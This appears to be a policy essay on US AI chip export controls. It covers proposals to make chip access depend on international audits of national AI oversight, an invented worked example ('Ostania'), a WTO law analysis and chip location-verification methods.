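Most governments that have tried to become independent in AI still rely on American companies. About 70 per cent of the national AI projects tracked by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. As a cheaper safeguard, Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments download open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to use, and keep them running on machines at home for their most important services. They put the cost at tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. They also want governments to negotiate for published criteria,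 advance consultation, exceptions for allies and remedies if access ends.

This insurance requires chips. The Chinese company Moonshot AI recommends running Kimi K3, a strong open-weight model it released in July 2026, on 64 or more of them. A ministry in Kuala Lumpur or Brasília now cannot buy even that many from Nvidia without a US licence. Chips that a government already has will keep working if the US changes its policy, so the June episode gives governments a reason to stock up while they can.

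The loss of access may also have been a one-off. Access partly returned within three weeks, and American developers earn enough abroad to lobby hard against a repeat. Woodward and Rogoyski, who published their paper as a draft before peer review, concede that they are generalising from a single case. They still expect the government to use the power again, because a June executive order set up a standing process for reviewing leading models before release.

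## Proposals to make chips the reward for passing an audit of AI oversight

BIS has never given a country better access to chips for regulating AI well. Since 2023, several researchers have proposed that chip-exporting countries do so. An international body would examine how a government oversees AI developers, and only countries that passed could freely import advanced chips.

### Three versions of the idea

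*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify states, rather than companies or individual AI projects, against agreed standards of oversight. The proposal borrows from the bodies that audit aviation regulators and money-laundering controls. A summary, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* (Trager, Kreps and Harack), says a country could fail because its rules were too lax or because it did not enforce them. The scheme would exclude AI that governments build for military or intelligence purposes.

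Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. For example, a carmaker that designed its brakes with a model from an uncertified country could not sell those cars in member countries. Trager and colleagues present a ban on exporting AI chips to uncertified countries as a possible addition, so the reward in their version is mainly access to members' markets.

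A country might have to adopt both bans to be certified. Countries outside the scheme would then lose more customers and suppliers each time a new member joined, so a scheme started by a few major countries could spread. Auditors would have to check a country's export controls as well as its AI law, because it cannot enforce a ban on chip exports without working controls.

Chips are more central to the proposal in *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024). Member countries would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keep chips and cloud computing from non-members. The rules would apply only to models whose abilities could threaten global security, and each government could treat other models as it liked. Experts from a central organisation would inspect members, and members would evaluate one another. A member that broke the rules could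 be expelled and lose access to advanced chips and models.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed the closest thing to a direct exchange of chips for a good audit. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would set and monitor safeguards. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, participating states would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state not found compliant under this system. They could reassess a state that later complied. The proposal would not restrict ordinary computing. Belfield and his co-authors had estimated that the most advanced AI chips make up less than one in 400,000 of all chips.

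| | Trager and colleagues | O'Keefe | Belfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who faces the audit | States | States | States, with monitoring of companies and data centres |
| Who does it | A new international organisation | An international organisation and fellow members | An international agency |
| What a failing country loses | Markets for goods containing its AI, and possibly chips | Chips, cloud computing and frontier models | Large shipments of the most advanced chips |
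| What a passing country gains | Trade with members | Chips and a share of AI's benefits | The right to buy chips in quantity |

*Reducing Global Imbalances in AI* (Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues, February 2026), to which Trager contributed, takes the importer's perspective. It asked the G7 to establish "enforceable guarantees" of safe and durable access to computing power, data, models and platforms. Such a guarantee would suit governments that saw Washington cut off Anthropic's models in June, but the G7 would still have to decide which countries deserved one.

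### A worked example

None of the three proposals specifies grades or how many chips a certificate would allow. The grades and numbers in the example below are invented, but the requirements mostly follow Belfield's.

Ostania is an imaginary country with a few data centres and no leading AI developer. A local cloud company wants 20,000 H100s, or about 317 million TPP. Assume that the United States now requires a licence for every uncertified country, and that Ostania has asked for an audit. The standard has four requirements:

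- Developers must notify the regulator and assess the risks before training a model with more than 10^26 operations.
- They must test a model for dangerous abilities before release, and the regulator must be able to check or repeat the tests.
- They must report serious incidents within 72 hours.
- The regulator can inspect data centres, stop a training run and order a company to withdraw a model.

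The auditors first check whether each requirement is in binding law, and then whether it works. Nobody has ever trained a model that large in Ostania, so the regulator has no record of enforcement, and the auditors test it with exercises instead. In one, officials have to use billing and electricity records to identify the largest AI job that any cloud company in the country ran in the previous three months. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates billing records as usable for monitoring now, although they miss machines that companies run for themselves.

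| Requirement | In law? | Works in practice? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and risk assessment | Yes | Yes | Officials found the largest job within a week |
| Safety tests | Yes | No | The regulator employs nobody who can run them |
| Incident reports | Yes | Yes | Companies using AI filed 11 reports, and officials followed up all of them |
| Power to inspect and stop | Yes | No | A court took five months to approve a trial inspection |

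The result determines how BIS treats licence applications:

| Grade | Result needed | Treatment of H100-class chips |
|---|---|---|
| A | All four in law and in practice | No licence for up to 100,000 per company per year |
| B | All four in law, at least two in practice | Presumption of approval for up to 50,000 per company per year |
| C | At least two in law | Case-by-case review |
| D | Anything less | Presumption of denial, except for small orders |

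For countries with grade A, BIS could add a new licence exception to Part 740 of its regulations, which contains the existing exceptions. Ostania gets a B, so the exporter has to apply for a licence but can expect approval. The data centre still has to pass a security check, and Ostania has to show that it can stop chips from leaving for China.

Two years later, the company has received 12,000 of its chips. The Ostanian government then halves the regulator's budget and incident reports go unread, leaving only one requirement working in practice. The audit body sends its findings to the government, waits 90 days for a response and lowers the grade to C. BIS then reviews the remaining 8,000 chips case by case.

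The company keeps the 12,000 chips it has. Running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, they could perform 10^26 operations in about eight months, so a downgrade would not stop anyone in Ostania from training a model large enough to need supervision. O'Keefe worried about this kind of problem, where a country leaves the agreement but keeps the chips. Belfield argues that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because newer ones soon make them uncompetitive. That should worry a cloud company competing with rivals, but it would do little to restrain a government that wanted to train one dangerous model.

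To recover its grade, Ostania restores the budget and asks for another visit. The auditors must start within 60 days and look only at what failed. If Ostania passes, BIS must return to a presumption of approval within 30 days. These deadlines exist because Thailand waited seven and a half years for the FAA to restore its rating after ICAO had removed its red flag.

### If the audit only advises

This example assumed that BIS had to follow the audit. Ostania's experience would be quite different if BIS only had to consider it.

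| Event | Binding audit | Advisory audit |
|---|---|---|
| Ostania earns a B | BIS presumes approval | BIS may still review case by case |
| The two countries quarrel over steel tariffs | No effect on chips | BIS can delay the order |
| US intelligence suspects that chips are leaking | BIS needs an agreed exception to stop them | BIS stops them at once |
| Ostania falls to a C | The presumption ends | BIS may keep approving orders from a useful ally |
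| Ostania regains its B | The presumption returns within 30 days | It may return years later, or never |

A government will consider this before it spends money on a regulator. Spending is worthwhile if:

p × q × V > C

Here p is the chance of passing, q is the chance that the exporter honours the result, V is the yearly value of the extra chips and C is the yearly cost of better oversight. Suppose that for Ostania p is 0.8, V is $100 million and C is $30 million. With a binding audit, q might be 0.95, and the expected reward would be $76 million a year. With an advisory audit, q might be 0.3, and the expected reward would be $24 million a year. That is less than the cost, so Ostania should not pay for better oversight unless it wants a better regulator for its own sake.

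Under a compromise, BIS could refuse only for a reason on a short published list, such as evidence of diversion. It could keep the evidence secret, but its refusal would lapse after 90 days unless the Commerce Secretary renewed it and informed Congress. If q were 0.8 under this rule, the expected reward would be $64 million. Most of the incentive would remain, and the United States could still react to a leak.

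V covers only chips that a country could not get without a certificate. V is currently close to zero for Poland because Polish companies already buy H100s without a licence. To give most countries a reason to seek certification, the United States would first have to bring back something like the worldwide licence requirement it abandoned in 2025. Many governments would see that as a punishment, even if a reward followed. A more modest scheme could start with the five countries BIS named in November 2026, where a certificate would bring real relief.

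### What auditors would find in twenty countries

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the rules an auditor would have to judge. It defines middle powers as jurisdictions that have no frontier developer but still influence how others' models are sold and regulated. The twenty include the European Union, the UAE, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Kenya, but not Malaysia, Indonesia or Thailand. The paper analyses texts on general-purpose AI up to 30 July 2026 in four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions with monitoring, and incident reporting.

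Sixteen of the twenty countries had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22 per cent of all provisions were in binding law. Nearly all of these countries would therefore fail an audit of what a regulator could enforce, although most would pass one that counted policy documents.

The researchers found 136 provisions on evaluating AI, for example, of which six were in binding law. Ninety provided for self-assessment and only thirty for an independent assessor, including some that allowed either. Most of the 136 did not define a passing result. Eleven of the jurisdictions had a body to evaluate AI, but only the European AI Office could act on its findings. The UK's AI Security Institute, for instance, tests models that companies submit voluntarily and cannot require the companies to change anything.

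On the standard used for Ostania, a few of the twenty might come out like this:

| Jurisdiction | What Schwab and colleagues found | Probable grade |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Binding rules in all four areas | A or B if enforcement works |
| South Korea | Binding duties on developers to assess risk, but no binding duty to report incidents | C |
| Brazil | Some binding rules, for example for courts and elections, but a general AI bill still pending | D |
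| Singapore | Detailed testing guidance that nobody has to follow | D |
| UAE | Binding provisions only in the data protection rules of a Dubai financial zone | D |
| Kenya | A demanding bill that parliament has not passed | D |
| South Africa | Nothing in scope after the government withdrew its draft policy | D |

The grades are guesses. Even South Korea's law is open to interpretation. Schwab and colleagues say in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU requires developers to evaluate their models, but in their detailed findings they count a Korean requirement to do so. If the standard required outside testers, the EU would fall short too, because its law lets developers test their own models.

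The UAE's D is the most awkward result, because BIS moved the country into its most favoured group in July 2026, when an oversight audit would have grouped it with South Africa. A president who wanted to keep the Gulf agreements would have to exempt the UAE or drop the audit.

Reading laws can also mislead an auditor. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey", even when it has no legal force. Bank supervisors have similar influence over the companies they license. Schwab and colleagues did not measure regulators' staff, budgets or technical skill, and they based their categories partly on the EU's own law, which helps to explain why the EU did well. An international standard would likewise favour whichever governments wrote it.

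### Strict AI laws do not stop smuggling

A country could earn an A for AI oversight and still let servers through to Shenzhen. If BIS gave it chips because of the A, China would benefit. A simple fix is to require a pass in export control as well and apply the worse of the two results. But if Ostania has an 80 per cent chance of passing each audit, and the chances are independent, it has only a 64 per cent chance of passing both. Requiring both would therefore cut its expected reward from $76 million to about $61 million, and it would have to pay for customs inspectors as well as AI specialists.

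The opposite conflict is harder to resolve. Singapore might have excellent customs officers but no binding AI law. Refusing it chips for failing the audit would make sense only if the United States worries about what people in Singapore might build, as well as about chips reaching China.

There are reasons to doubt that an exporting country should worry much about weak AI oversight in the countries that import its chips. The most capable models come mainly from the United States and China, and few developers elsewhere could afford to match them. Anton Leicht, whose work Schwab and colleagues discuss, argues that middle powers would do better to govern how people use AI than to try to constrain those who build it. Belfield worries instead about a "compute haven", a country that attracts developers by not supervising them. An American company facing strict rules at home could train its next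 model there. That is a good reason to audit countries with very large data centres, but not a country with a few hundred chips.

### What the exporter would have to give up

The United States uses chip exports to pursue many goals besides good regulation. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) supported data-centre partnerships in the Gulf but wanted safeguards to stop Saudi Arabia and the UAE overtaking the United States in computing power. A country might pass its audit and still have its chip imports limited by such safeguards. Officials would also lose a bargaining tool if they could no longer offer chips in return for investment or military cooperation.

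O'Keefe expects allies to push the other way. The export controls depend on governments such as the Dutch and the Japanese, and he thinks these governments may eventually want formal procedures that restrain the more powerful members. They have some leverage, since the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for advanced chips. But in the rules and agreements of 2025 and 2026, Washington chose the favoured countries itself. It would probably accept a binding audit only with broad exceptions for national security, and broader exceptions would make a certificate worth less.

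Washington could also find it embarrassing to demand oversight it lacks at home. In January 2025 the Trump administration revoked the executive order that had made developers report their largest training runs. California has a law on catastrophic risks from advanced models, but the scheme would need a rule on whether a state law could qualify the whole country for a certificate. Other suppliers have gaps too. Belfield names the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea as the places whose companies control the chip supply chain. Judging by the survey, only the Netherlands would do well, because of EU law. Japan has no binding rules on general-purpose AI, and Taiwan has no duty to report serious incidents.

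The nuclear treaty dealt with a similar problem by exempting the five countries that already had weapons, and other governments have resented the exemption ever since. Belfield accepts that critics could call his agreement unfair for the same reason. A better answer would be to give suppliers the same audit and a fixed period, perhaps three years, to pass it. Trager and colleagues propose that the founding members agree on the standards, which would at least give each a reason to choose rules it could follow.

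### When buyers have somewhere else to go

Chips are a good reward only while buyers cannot get them elsewhere. O'Keefe concedes that if China builds an independent chip industry, his scheme will be much weaker unless China joins. Huawei did not have enough chips to supply many foreign customers in 2025, but that could change in the ten years it might take to set up an international organisation. The International Atomic Energy Agency did not agree its model for full inspections until thirteen years after its founding.

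The import ban that Trager and colleagues propose would remain an incentive for longer than access to chips, because a country that bought all its chips from Huawei would still want to sell cars and software to Europe and America. But the ban would be harder to run, because a customs officer cannot see which AI model helped to design a brake. Members would have to rely on declarations from manufacturers and check a sample of them.

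### Countries with few inspectors

Kenya's bill would require developers to assess risks before release and would have a regulator accredit outside auditors. Passing the bill would cost less than carrying it out, because Kenya would have to hire people who can test advanced models, and AI companies pay them far more. A scheme that graded countries on how they oversee AI in practice, as well as on their laws, could therefore give most of the chips to countries that were already rich.

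The simplest reply is to audit only countries that want a lot of chips. A thousand H100s would take about eight years to perform 10^26 operations, so Kenya would not need a regulator able to supervise the world's largest developers for one of its universities to have that many. Belfield's agreement would restrict only large quantities of chips for much the same reason. Kenya could also use a certified country's laboratory for the tests, or share a regulator with its neighbours, as EU members partly do through the AI Office.

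O'Keefe goes further and would make richer members pay. They could offer poorer members cheap access to finished models, computing capacity to run them, training for officials or cash. He admits that arms-control bodies have often struggled for funds and that many people in poorer countries are disappointed with the nuclear agency's programmes. American experts did help Mexico regain its aviation rating, but the United States had a busy air route to protect and might make less effort for a country that buys few chips.

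### World trade law

The World Trade Organization's main agreement on trade in goods requires members to treat exports to all other members equally favourably, and generally forbids them to ban exports or restrict them through licences. A chip rule that favoured certified countries would break both requirements unless it fell under an exception.

The obvious exception is the one for security, which covers supplies for military establishments and action in an "emergency in international relations". The United States insists that it alone can judge its security interests, but WTO panels rejected that view in 2019, in a case about Russia, and again in 2022, in cases about American steel and aluminium tariffs. The security argument is easier to make for keeping chips from the Chinese army than for refusing them to Brazil over its lack of a rule on incident reports.

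The exception for measures that protect human life might fit an AI safety audit better, but a country using it must not discriminate arbitrarily between places in similar circumstances. A dispute about shrimp shows what this can mean. In the 1990s the United States banned shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets, and India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the aim but ruled against how the United States had pursued it. American officials had required other countries to adopt essentially the US programme, given some three years to adapt and others only four months, and refused certificates without a hearing or written reasons. The United States then agreed to accept different programmes that worked equally well. Malaysia challenged the revised system and lost in 2001.

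A government can make trade depend on how another country regulates, at least for imports, if it applies a flexible standard fairly. An audit with published criteria, written findings and a right of reply would meet that condition much better than the January 2025 tiers, which had none of these features.

A country that lost out might still get little help from the WTO. The Appellate Body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses before a panel can appeal and leave the dispute unresolved. China began a case against the American chip controls in December 2022, but the controls have continued. In practice, WTO law is more useful for guiding the design of a fair scheme than for deterring an unfair one.

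### Checking the chips instead

If the main fear is diversion, BIS could check the chips and scrutinize the importing country less. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments register chips, identify buyers and verify the chips' locations after sale. It would combine these measures with export controls, limits on chip production and hardware that caps how much computing a machine can do. It aims to make dangerously large training runs impossible, so it does not need to reward anyone for good regulation.

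The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, is narrower than these proposals and sets no conditions on the importing country's laws. As introduced, it would require advanced chips to have a location verification mechanism before export. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had gone somewhere it should not be or that someone had tampered with the mechanism.

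The best-developed method for checking a chip's location improves on the ping times that BIS suggested in the Diffusion Framework. The server sends a coded challenge that only the genuine chip has the key to answer, so a smuggler cannot leave another machine in its place. A signal in optical fibre needs about 80 milliseconds to travel 8,000 kilometres and back, so the extra delay for a chip diverted from Europe to China would be easy to measure. Belfield's estimate of a few microseconds for this delay is surely too low. Moving a chip from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen would add at least 25 milliseconds. Moving it from Singapore to Johor, just across the border, might add only a quarter of a millisecond, which ordinary network delays could hide.

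A late reply from a chip may mean only that the network is slow. No reply is even harder to interpret, because the chip may be broken, switched off by its owner, or running in Shenzhen without an outside connection. Someone has to check in person, and in Malaysia they will probably need the government's cooperation.

Because location checks do not detect renting, officials also need to know who the customer is and what the chip is doing. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model, using signs such as power use and network traffic. Even at that accuracy, most of its alarms would be false if few jobs were AI training. Suppose a data centre runs 1,000 jobs, of which 20 are AI training, and the software is right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds. It would catch 19 of the 20 but also flag 49 of the other 980. Nobody has systematically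 tested how accurate it is when customers disguise their work.

Chips could also count their own operations. H100s already have counters, but Nvidia built them to find faults, and an operator can access them through the chip's basic software. Ansari reports an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop purpose-built meters, which would then take another four years to spread widely. If work began in January 2027, the meters would become common between mid-2032 and early 2035. Ansari warns that by then chip production may be too dispersed for a few governments to insist on them.

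Even a perfect meter would show only that someone had performed 10^26 operations. A regulator would still have to decide whether the resulting model was safe and be able to stop its release, and an oversight audit would examine those abilities. Belfield would therefore use both methods, starting with the chips. Governments would first set up a registry, which could begin with reports from just six companies, then audit suppliers at random and add security features to the hardware. They would withhold chips from countries outside the international agency only in the last phase.
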